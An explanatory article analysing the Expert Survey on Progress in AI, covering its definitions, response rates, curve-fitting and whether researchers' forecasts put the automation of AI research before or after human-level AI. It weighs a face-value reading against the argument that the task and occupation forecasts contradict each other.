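# What surveys of AI researchers say about whether AI research is automated before human-level AI

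## What the surveys asked, and of whom

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run with academic partners since 2016. Its respondents are researchers who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. Its best-known results are the years by which these researchers expect machines to outdo people at every task, at every occupation, at a few named jobs and at a long list of narrow tasks. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), respondents to the 2016 wave gave machines a 50% chance of beating human workers at every task within 45 years. For the occupation "AI researcher", the median estimate was 80 years among respondents who had taken their first degree in Europe, and longer among those from Asia and North America. These estimates seem inconsistent, because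 AI research consists of tasks, so a machine that outdoes people at every task should already outdo them at AI research.

Much of the argument over what this means turns on the wording of the questions and on the arithmetic behind the published years.

### Every task, every occupation, and the narrow tasks

The "every task" milestone is called high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Since 2016, the core of its definition has been that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 waves, gives the rest of the wording. The surveys asked respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, as in serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to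 assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption".

"Better" and "more cheaply" are separate conditions, so a machine that matched the best surgeons at ten times their cost would not count. "Feasibility, not adoption" means that a hospital's refusal to buy the machine, or a law against using it, does not affect the date of HLMI. "Every task" is the hardest condition to meet. Taken literally, it means HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task, so no task that human workers do can become automatable after HLMI, apart from the jury-type exceptions.

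The "every occupation" milestone is full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation becomes "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for jury members and the same instruction about feasibility. FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, that is, when for any occupation such machines "could be built". Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents estimated when four particular occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The AI-researcher date in the opening puzzle comes from these questions, so it refers to the whole job and, like HLMI, requires machines to do the work both better and more cheaply than humans.

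The surveys used a different standard for narrow tasks. There were 32 of these tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023, ranging from folding laundry and winning at Angry Birds to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents estimated when each would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task could therefore count as feasible even if no laboratory had built a system to do it or would choose to.

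Several narrow tasks are pieces of research work. Their full wording is in the preprint of the journal article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

- Fine-tune an existing open-source language model from a one-sentence description, so that it improves on a benchmark chosen in advance.
- Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an exercise in which volunteers try to reproduce published results.
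- Take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study that bears on it, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference.
- Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "routinely and autonomously", and come up with the theorems as well.

The machine has to do the first three without further human input. None of the four has a cost condition. A machine that produced one acceptable conference paper at enormous expense would satisfy the paper-writing task, even if human researchers remained cheaper and the occupation "AI researcher" was therefore not yet automatable by the survey's definition. The task also covers only part of the job, because the machine is given its research question. A respondent could therefore coherently date the paper-writing task well before the occupation, but it is much harder to find a coherent reason for dating the occupation after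 HLMI.

### Four waves of respondents

AI Impacts has run the survey four times with largely the same questions. The first wave, in May and June 2016, went to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second, run in the summer of 2022, as a rerun of the first. The second wave went to a random half of the people who had published at the same conferences in 2021, because AI Impacts had split its list of addresses evenly with another survey.

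The third wave, in October 2023, was far larger. AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In a small pilot, people offered a $50 reward replied at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. Adding the venues seems not to have changed the results much. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the whole sample.

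The fourth wave dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Wave | Invited | Replies | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
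|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 259 | 97 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | half of the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 461 | 202 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | 774 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | not reported by Portfolio | not reported by Portfolio | 2042 |

The answer counts for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues' preprint, and the 2016 counts are from before data cleaning. For the 2022 wave, Portfolio gives 2059, the forecast AI Impacts first published. Later changes to the code and cleaning rules moved it to 2060.

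With response rates of 10% to 21%, people with strong opinions may be over-represented. The researchers tried to limit this by keeping the invitations vague about the subject, and they checked for it afterwards. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 authors who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which is evidence that enthusiasts and worriers did not dominate the sample. These checks rule out a large skew in the traits measured, but not a skew in opinions about AI among people who share those traits.

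The first wave was mostly academic, with 82% of respondents working in universities and 21% in industry, including some who worked in both. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports the researchers' caution that people at the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These people are also the most likely to have seen AI systems take over parts of their own research. It is plausible, but only a guess, that they would give earlier dates for "AI researcher". The survey data is also getting old, as the most recent answers are from the end of 2024.

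Respondents' forecasts have varied more with where they studied than with how eminent they are. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia forecast HLMI in 30 years and those with one from North America in 74 years, while neither citations nor seniority predicted the answer. The gap was smaller in 2023, when respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A different mix of countries would still have produced a somewhat different overall forecast.

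### Who saw which questions

Each respondent got a random subset of the questions to keep the questionnaire short (the 2016 version took about 12 minutes). The HLMI and FAOL questions went to different random groups, and in 2023 the HLMI group was more than twice the size of the FAOL group.

Respondents in the FAOL group answered in a fixed order. They first estimated when the four named occupations would be automated, then thought of an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated its date, and finally estimated the date for all occupations. The HLMI group was not asked about individual occupations first. The instruction to assume no major disruption to science appeared only before the HLMI questions.

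No respondent gave dates for both "every task" and "AI researcher", so the puzzle comes from comparing two groups who answered different questions. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, a large difference between them is unlikely to reflect different kinds of people. But it does not show that any one person believes machines will master every task before they master AI research.

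The narrow tasks were in a separate part of the survey. In 2023, each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of the 39 tasks, which gave roughly 250 estimates per task. The 2016 sample was much smaller, and some tasks had as few as 24 estimates.

### From three answers to a pooled forecast

For each milestone, respondents gave three estimates, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities format, in which they estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half got the fixed-years format, in which they estimated the probability that the milestone would have arrived within each of three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last horizon was 40 years, a mistake in an early wave that the researchers kept for consistency. Each respondent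 kept the same format throughout.

Someone with a settled view should give equivalent answers in both formats, but in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents gave later dates in the fixed-years format. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers weight them equally.

Three points are not yet a forecast for every year, so the next step is to draw a curve through them. The researchers use the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers fix each curve: a shape $k$, which governs how the rise begins, and a scale $\theta$, in years, which stretches it along the time axis. The probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

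$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx .$$

In the 2016 wave, the researchers chose $k$ and $\theta$ for each respondent by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated points.

A hypothetical respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The curve that best fits her answers has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It comes within one percentage point of each answer and also provides estimates for years she didn't mention, such as about 24% within 10 years and about 70% within 30. If she had been in the fixed-years group, which was asked about HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, the same beliefs would have led her to answer about 24%, 50% and 82%, and her curve would have been much the same.

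A second invented respondent gives 20, 80 and 200 years for the same three probabilities, so his curve has the same shape as the first respondent's but is stretched over four times as many years. Pooling the two means averaging their probabilities for each calendar year. At year 20, her probability is 50% and his is 9%, so the pooled probability is about 30%. It reaches 50% around year 37, which falls between her year 20 and his year 80 but before their midpoint, year 50.

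The real pooled forecast averages many more curves in the same way. For HLMI in 2023, the average across 1,714 respondents reached 50% in 2047, 24 years out. Newspapers quote this "50% year", and the table above lists it, but the typical respondent's own 50% year can differ. Respondents can also disagree widely even when the error band around the curve is narrow. The band shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, while individual forecasts stayed widely scattered.

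Before fitting curves, the researchers discarded incomplete answers and ones that made no sense, such as probabilities that fell as the horizon lengthened. In 2023 this removed roughly 1,350 of 17,793 answers. They kept "never" as an answer and entered it as 100 million years. A respondent who thinks machines will never replace AI researchers therefore in effect adds a flat line at zero to the average, which lowers the pooled curve at every date.

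The method produces a separate curve for each milestone, using answers from the respondents who received that question. No one estimates the chance that one milestone comes before another.

### Weaker definitions in other surveys

Earlier surveys of AI experts set a lower bar for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. ESPAI uses the same term, but Müller and Bostrom's definition required only that a machine could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues started from this wording in 2016 and deliberately made it more demanding by requiring machines to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They noted that weaker definitions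 should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, surveyed AI and robotics experts in 2017 and got median dates of 2061 and 2065. Grace and colleagues, who reported 2057 for their own machine learning respondents, described his question as almost identical to theirs and took the similar results as a sign that the choice of experts matters little. That comparison is only as good as the match in wording. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, drawing 524 participants from 2,652 invitations. As AI Impacts pointed out, their survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its dates do not extend the ESPAI series. Such differences between surveys are easy to miss when they are listed together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field,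 lists Müller and Bostrom's survey next to the ESPAI papers among the major expert surveys.

The change of definition may shift the date of human-level AI by only a few years, but it matters a great deal for the order of events. Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, a machine could do most professions as well as a typical worker while humans still did AI research, which is one profession among hundreds and hardly a typical one. A respondent could therefore put human-level AI in 2045 and the automation of AI research in 2100 without contradiction. Under ESPAI's definition, which covers "every task", those two dates would contradict each other. A respondent who skimmed that definition and answered with the older, looser idea of human-level AI in mind would still put the events in that order.

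## The view that AI research will be among the last jobs automated

The simplest reading of the ESPAI answers takes them at face value. In 2016, respondents expected machines to take over truck driving and shop work within about fifteen years, surgery by the middle of the century, and AI research around the end of the century or later. On this reading, the respondents meant what they said and had good reasons for it.

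The people who ran the surveys do not argue for this reading. Grace and colleagues call the late date for automating all occupations "surprising" beside the date for all tasks, and write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suspects in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents chose not to think too hard about what their late dates imply. The case set out here is therefore an interpretation of the data, and the closest thing to people who hold the view are the many respondents who gave late dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and looks at how likely each respondent's curve makes it that all occupations will be automated by 2080 and by 2100. The answers form two big clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. Everyone in the low cluster thinks that at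 least one job will remain unautomated past the end of the century, though their curves do not show which.

### Dates for the four occupations

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues printed the year by which the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of automation for three of the four occupations. For 2022 and 2023, they plotted the dates on a chart and described in words how they had moved. The table gives the printed year where there is one, and otherwise the limits those descriptions imply.

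| Occupation | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | after 2027 | after 2027, before the 2022 date | not reported by Portfolio |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | after 2031 | after 2031, before the 2022 date | not reported by Portfolio |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | after 2053, before the 2022 date | not reported by Portfolio |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | before the 2016 date | about 25 years before the 2022 date | not reported by Portfolio |
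| All occupations (FAOL) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

For the AI-researcher row, Grace and colleagues published the 2016 date only by the region where respondents took their first degree: 2096 for Europe, 2125 for Asia and 2140 for North America. The pooled year for each of the other three occupations falls within the range of its regional years, so the pooled AI-researcher year very probably does too. AI Impacts announced that respondents in 2023 expected AI researchers to be fully automatable "a quarter of a century earlier" than respondents in 2022 had. Since the 2022 date was earlier than the 2016 one, the 2023 date can be no later than about 2115, or about 2070 if the 2016 pooled year was close to the European figure. Anyone can compute the exact year from the anonymised answers, which are public through AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and Adamczewski has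 released code that redraws the AI-researcher curve from them.

The chart in Grace and colleagues' journal article shows truck driver and retail salesperson among the near-term tasks, on an axis marked from 2025 to 2035. Surgeon and AI researcher are on an axis marked from 2050 to 2150, next to the milestones for all tasks and all occupations.

A defender of the face-value reading can use that split as evidence. The answers about retail salespeople count against the idea that people give late dates for any whole job because a job sounds like more than a list of tasks. Adamczewski found that 2023 respondents in the fixed-years format gave a median 90% chance that retail salespeople would be fully automatable within 50 years, and more than a quarter of them gave 100%. The same group gave a median 10% chance that all occupations would be automated in the same period. So these respondents were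 willing to forecast the automation of a whole job, but they thought some jobs would take far longer than others, as the face-value reading requires.

### The regional figures

The 2016 regional table is the most detailed set of forecasts Grace and colleagues have published for when AI researchers' work could be automated. It gives the number of years from 2016 until the forecast probability reaches 50%. The last column adds the HLMI figure for the two regions that have one in the paper's text.

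| Region of first degree | Truck driver | Retail salesperson | Surgeon | AI researcher | All occupations | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 13.2 | 18.8 | 46.4 | 80.0 | 130.8 | not stated |
| North America | 10.6 | 20.2 | 41.0 | 123.6 | 168.6 | 74 |
| Asia | 10.2 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 109.0 | 104.2 | 30 |

In every region, AI researcher comes last of the four occupations. Its figure is 1.7 times the one for surgeons in Europe, three times in North America and three and a half times in Asia.

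The regions that disagreed most about when HLMI would arrive nearly agreed about when AI research would be automated. Respondents from North America put HLMI 44 years later than respondents from Asia did, which is two and a half times as far away. For AI researcher, the two groups were only 14.6 years apart, a difference of 13%. In a regression on individual answers, respondents from Europe had HLMI horizons about two-thirds longer than those from Asia, yet they gave the earliest date for AI researcher. General optimism about machines seems to have had little to do with how soon respondents expected machines to do AI research. This makes sense on the face-value reading, because a judgement about research draws on knowledge of research and would not simply follow from a general view about AI.

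North American respondents expected AI research to be automated about 50 years after the date their region gave for machines outperforming people at every task. For Asian respondents, the gap was 79 years.

Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations in 2016. If the regions were represented in that group as they were among respondents generally, each row of the table rests on roughly 25 to 30 people. The Asian row dates "AI researcher" almost five years after "all occupations", which cannot be right, because AI researcher is one of the occupations. A few odd answers among thirty would be enough to produce that result. The consistent order of the four jobs is much better supported than any single number in the table, and the apparent agreement between Asia and North America could be partly luck.

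### What respondents named as the last job

Respondents in the FAOL group also wrote in a job that they expected to be among the last to go. In 2023, Grace and colleagues sorted the written answers by the job families of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The five most common were:

- Computer and Mathematical: 91 answers
- Life, Physical, and Social Science: 77
- Healthcare Practitioners and Technical: 56
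- Management: 49
- Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media: 39

Respondents had no list to choose from for this question, so it is a useful check on the dates. The two most frequently named job families, which contain most scientific and technical research jobs, account for 168 of the 312 answers in the top five families.

The result supports the face-value reading less than it first appears to. O*NET's "Computer and Mathematical" family includes computer scientists, but also programmers, statisticians, mathematicians and people who run computer networks. The figure of 91 is therefore an upper limit on how many of those answers were "AI researcher", and the true number could be much lower. Question order may also have mattered, because respondents had just dated the four named jobs and had dated "AI researcher" latest. The 774 people who answered the question about all occupations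 disagreed widely about which job would be automated last, and even the most popular family probably attracted no more than about one in eight of them. Still, the written answers show that many respondents, on their own, named some kind of scientific or technical work.

### The research tasks came last among the tasks

Forecasts for narrow tasks show a similar pattern, with smaller gaps between the dates. In 2016, respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. They expected proving publishable theorems to take 43.4 years, almost as long as HLMI, at 45 years.

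In 2023 the tasks more than ten years away were nearly all research. Grace and colleagues' preprint contains a slip here, since it puts the number of such tasks at four and then lists six. The journal version corrects the number to six. They are:

- replicating a machine learning paper (12 years)
- working out the equations that govern a virtual world by spending time in it (12 years)
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years)
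- carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up as a paper for a leading conference (19 years)
- proving publishable theorems (22 years)
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years)

Four of these tasks are research, and finding the laws of a virtual world is similar to physics research. Only the wiring is a different kind of work. In 2023, respondents expected that the last of the 39 tasks to be automated would mostly be work that scientists do.

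The list also shows that respondents thought research was harder to automate when the machine has to find a worthwhile result for itself than when the task has a definite target. They expected that by 2028 a machine could fine-tune a language model to beat a benchmark chosen in advance. The forecast for winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students in which every problem has a known solution, fell from 33.8 years in 2016 to within ten years in 2023. The forecast for proving theorems that the machine must first think of stayed at 22 years.

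### Reasons for believing the dates

The first argument for taking the answers at face value is that the respondents know AI research from doing it, whereas they know most of the other jobs in the survey only from outside. Their dates for surgeons or truck drivers rest on what they know about machines. In their own work, they have seen how much of a project goes into choosing the question, noticing that a result is too good to be true, and deciding what to drop. Grace and colleagues say more generally that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but warn that they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The median respondent in 2023 had also worked in their area for only five years, which is long enough to know experiments and papers well but probably too short for most to have run a laboratory or set a research programme.

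Another argument is that a job is more than the tasks anyone lists for it. The occupation includes choosing the research question, which the paper-writing task hands to the machine, and a job becomes automatable only when its last part does. If $T_i$ is the date at which part $i$ of a job becomes automatable, the date for the whole job is the latest of these, and so

$$P(T_{\text{job}} \le t) = P(\max_i T_i \le t) \le \min_i P(T_i \le t).$$

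Suppose a job has five parts and each has an 80% chance of being automatable by 2045. If the five chances are independent, the chance that all five parts are automatable by then is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If a single advance would make all five automatable, the chance is 80%. The true chance is presumably somewhere in between. The resulting lag between automating one task and automating the whole job could put the occupation decades after 2042, the year implied by the 19-year forecast for the paper-writing task. This is the best available explanation for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts, but it doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts for the occupation and HLMI, because HLMI covers every task in the job.

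AI research is also open-ended, and feedback on it is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names two bottlenecks that current evidence on automating AI research does not capture. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has really improved a model. The report uses these points to explain why experts disagree about how much automated research would speed up AI, but they are also relevant to whether AI research will be automated late. Machines learn fastest where they can try something many times and quickly find out whether it worked. If one trial of a research idea takes weeks of computing and ends in an unclear result, they have few trials to learn from. The survey's tasks fit this explanation, since a fixed benchmark came early and an open question late. Theorems fit it less well because a proof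 can be checked, though the survey's task also requires the machine to choose the theorems.

Finally, the result recurs across surveys, which is good evidence that respondents do answer this way but weak evidence that they are right. AI researcher had the latest date of the four jobs in all three regions in 2016. It stayed among the distant milestones in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 the date for all occupations was still 2098, according to Portfolio. An accident of one sample would probably have disappeared by now, but a misunderstanding built into the question would not have, since AI Impacts has kept the wording largely the same.

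### Do researchers overrate their own job?

Most people can list more of the difficulties in their own work than in other people's. If AI researchers are the same, they will have predicted too late a date for the automation of their own job and too early a date for everyone else's, and anyone who takes their forecasts at face value will have mistaken a common bias for expert knowledge.

The changes between waves give this objection some support. Respondents after 2016 gave later dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, and an earlier date for AI researcher. This would fit if the 2016 respondents had underrated the difficulty of other people's jobs and overrated the difficulty of their own, and later respondents had partly corrected both mistakes. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks across the waves and found that 15 had moved later since 2016 and only three earlier.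 The three included proving publishable theorems, which moved from about 2059 to about 2045, and the Putnam competition. These changes could also have happened without bias. Language models improved a great deal between 2016 and 2023 while robots improved much less, so anyone who followed the field would have moved the dates for intellectual work earlier and those for physical work later.

Professional vanity alone does not easily explain some of the respondents' other answers. In 2023, they thought machines would take longer to master wiring a house (17 years) than replicating a machine learning paper (12 years). They also expected a publishable mathematics theorem to come later than a publishable machine learning paper. They put surgery after 2053, later than the 2047 they gave for every task (HLMI). Whatever led them to date skilled jobs after HLMI therefore also affected their answer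 about a job that none of them was likely to do.

If the 2016 respondents overestimated the time until their own job could be automated by a factor of two, but did not overestimate it for surgeons, the corrected estimates for AI researchers would be about 62 years for respondents from North America, 55 for Asia and 40 for Europe, against 41, 31 and 46 for surgeons. A bias of this size would bring the dates much closer together, but AI research would still be the last of the four jobs for respondents from North America and Asia, though not for those from Europe. By 2023 a smaller bias would have been enough to change the order, because the date for AI researchers had moved at least 25 years earlier while the date for surgeons had moved later.

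Nobody has asked surgeons or truck drivers to estimate when both their own jobs and AI research will be automated, using ESPAI's definitions. If surgeons put surgery last and AI research well before it, AI researchers' expertise would be a much weaker reason to take their forecasts at face value. If surgeons also put AI research last, professional vanity could not explain why AI researchers put it last.

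## The view that the answers contradict one another

HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task, including every task in AI research. Anyone who thinks that some part of AI research will not be automatable until 2100 should therefore also think that HLMI will not arrive before 2100. Yet the pooled forecasts put HLMI in the middle of the century and the automation of AI researchers well after it. The best defence of the later date is that a job becomes automatable only when its last part does, but the same reasoning implies a late date for HLMI too. On this view, at least one of the dates must be wrong, and the forecasts cannot establish the order of events unless we know which.

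### The last task sets the date

Let $T_i$ be the date at which machines can do task $i$ better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI requires this of every task, so

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max_i T_i .$$

If HLMI has arrived by some year $t$, every single task has become automatable by that year. The chance of HLMI by year $t$ therefore cannot exceed the chance for any one task:

$$F_i(t) \ge F_{\text{HLMI}}(t) \quad \text{for every task } i \text{ and every year } t,$$

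where $F(t)$ is the probability that a milestone has arrived by year $t$. On a chart, the curve for any single task must lie on or above the HLMI curve in every year. It follows that each task must reach 10%, 50% or any other level no later than HLMI does, so the published years are enough to expose a breach at those levels.

The condition applies whether a respondent expects HLMI next year or in a thousand years, and whether they expect tasks to be automated together or one by one. It also applies to pooled answers. If each respondent's curve for a task lies on or above their own curve for HLMI, the average of the task curves lies on or above the average of the HLMI curves. Fitting a smooth curve to three stated points can make the curves cross slightly, but not by decades.

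A job made only of tasks becomes automatable when its last task does, which cannot be later than the last task of all. FAOL is the date of the last job, so

$$T_{\text{FAOL}} = \max_k T_{\text{job } k} \le T_{\text{HLMI}} .$$

FAOL could come in the same year as HLMI, or somewhat earlier because some things people do belong to no occupation. The argument rules out only FAOL coming after HLMI, which is the order the respondents gave. The argument's weak point is the claim that occupations are "made only of tasks", which the strongest reply disputes.

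### Every task before every occupation, in all four waves

For the first three waves, the preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the years in which each pooled forecast reaches 10% and 50%. For 2024, Portfolio gives the 50% years. The last column is the number of years from the survey to FAOL divided by the number of years from the survey to HLMI.

| Wave | HLMI 10% | FAOL 10% | HLMI 50% | FAOL 50% | Gap at 50% | Ratio of distances |
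|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | not reported by Portfolio | not reported by Portfolio | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Every pair of dates in the table puts FAOL after HLMI, which is the forbidden order. A large minority who think that some job will never be automatable can keep the FAOL curve below 50% for a very long time, so the 50% year is sensitive to them. The 10% year matters because it depends mostly on the optimists, and they also put FAOL 10 to 21 years after HLMI.

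In 2016 respondents put "every occupation" 2.7 times as far away as "every task", and by the end of 2024 they put it about four times as far away. The two forecasts therefore agree less in relative terms, even though the gap between them at 50% has shrunk since 2022. The gap has narrowed only because respondents now expect both milestones sooner.

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date also moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Forecasts for two descriptions of one event should not move in opposite directions, but the FAOL forecasts in those surveys rest on only 97 and 202 answers, so chance may account for much of the movement.

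Mixing respondents from different countries does not explain the gap. In 2016, North American and Asian respondents disagreed a great deal about both milestones, yet each group put FAOL more than 70 years after HLMI.

### Single jobs and a single mathematics problem

The condition also fails for single jobs, which weakens the defense that FAOL is a special case because it covers all jobs at once. In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher was decades after the date for HLMI in both regions for which the 2017 paper gives both dates. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for AI researcher was still later than 2050, while the forecast for HLMI was 2047.

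In 2016, survey respondents expected machines to outperform surgeons eight years before HLMI, which is a coherent order. By 2023 they expected HLMI first, in effect forecasting that machines would outdo people at every task while surgeons were still better at surgery.

One contradiction in the 2023 wave concerns tasks rather than occupations. Respondents put HLMI, which covers every task, 24 years away, but put solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away.

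This clash is weaker than the others. Only about 250 people estimated a date for the mathematics problem, and respondents disagree widely on nearly every question, so a difference of three years could be noise. The definitions also allow for a gap, because HLMI requires machines to do every task better than human workers, and human workers have not solved these problems. Machines could outdo every living mathematician and still fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis for another decade. However, the survey lets the machine choose from a list of such problems, and mathematicians do occasionally solve a famous old one. A machine better than all of them ought to solve one fairly soon, though that could well mean three years.

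The dates for the other research tasks are harder to reconcile with the date for HLMI. Respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, only two years before HLMI. But HLMI also requires AI to wire houses (17 years) and do thousands of tasks that AI Impacts never listed, some of which will surely turn out harder than anyone expects. Unless AI masters all these tasks at nearly the same time, it should master the last one well after the expected date for any particular one.

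### How far the last job should lag behind the others

Suppose there are only three jobs in the world, and each has a 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2060. If the three are independent, the chance that machines can do all of them by 2060 is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\% .$$

The 50% year for "all jobs" is therefore later than 2060, even though no single job has a later 50% year than that. To make an even chance of all three, each job needs a chance of about 79%. How long that takes depends on the shape of the curves. If, from 2023 on, each job that is still safe has the same chance of falling in any given year, the pooled date for all three is the solution of

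$$\left(1 - 2^{-t/37}\right)^3 = 0.5 ,$$

which is $t \approx 84$ years, or 2107. Three jobs dated 2060 give an "all jobs" date 47 years later, without any mistake by the forecaster. With ten such jobs, the chance that all have fallen by 2060 is about 0.1%.

The automation dates of real jobs are not independent, and dependence shortens the lag between the typical job and the last one, as it does for the parts of a single job. A respondent who thinks that different jobs need different advances can therefore reasonably date FAOL decades after the typical job. Much of the gap between the 2116 forecast for FAOL and the earlier dates for truck drivers and shop workers would arise because FAOL depends on the last job to be automated.

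There is no such reason to expect HLMI early. It covers every task in every one of those jobs, so it should come no sooner than FAOL, and the date for "every task" is the one that needs explaining. The 2047 forecast could be right if tasks are automated at nearly the same time, once some general method works. But then jobs would also be automated at nearly the same time, and 2116 would be far too late for FAOL. The two forecasts can't both be right, however closely the automation of one task depends on the automation of others.

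The arithmetic does not prove that the 2047 date is wrong. Respondents may have dated occupations too late for other reasons, such as overrating the difficulty of skilled work. Each set of answers is fairly consistent on its own. In 2023, 38 of the 39 narrow tasks had dates before HLMI, as they should. In 2016, respondents from Europe and North America put the automation of all occupations 45 to 51 years after the automation of AI researchers, which is also a possible order. The conflict is between the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations.

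### The order depends on the yardstick

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher fell after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and before the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). The surveyed researchers therefore expected AI research to be automated before human-level AI if that term means FAOL, but after it if the term means HLMI.

Neither headline would tell readers much about AI research. "AI researcher" is one of the occupations that FAOL covers, as are dentist and roofer, so respondents could not coherently date its automation after FAOL. If a job is made only of tasks, the definitions also rule out AI research being automated after HLMI.

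The answers still give some information about when AI research is automated relative to other jobs. It was the last of the four named occupations, and in two of the three regions it came long before the last job of all. But that comparison uses only the occupation questions, so it leaves open whether machines will take over AI research before they reach human level in any broader sense. HLMI is the only forecast of human level that is independent of those questions, and the respondents' HLMI date conflicts with their dates for jobs.

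### Two groups of respondents

AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups, so the contradiction is between the groups' average answers, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. That is a weaker criticism than saying that AI researchers contradict themselves, since no respondent is known to have given both dates. A person shown both questions might have noticed the problem and changed one of the answers.

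The researchers assigned the groups at random, though, so the group averages are evidence about individuals. If every respondent held coherent views and answered according to them, the FAOL curve would lie on or above the HLMI curve, apart from sampling error. With 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, the standard error of the difference between the two curves is at most about two percentage points in any year.

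The 2023 forecast puts the chance of FAOL by 2037 at 10%. It puts the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so a steady climb would give about 30% by 2037. Pooled curves like these usually climb faster early on, which would make the figure higher, so the gap would be at least 20 points. That gap is an average, and one respondent's own gap can be at most 100 points, which requires certainty that HLMI will arrive by 2037 and that FAOL will not. So if the same people had answered both questions as the two groups did, at least a fifth of them would have given HLMI by 2037 a better chance than FAOL by 2037. Few people are that certain, so the true share is probably a good deal larger.

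Obvious carelessness is too rare to explain this. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 196 people, about 7% of respondents, contradicted themselves within a single question by giving a milestone a lower chance of having arrived by a later date than by an earlier one.

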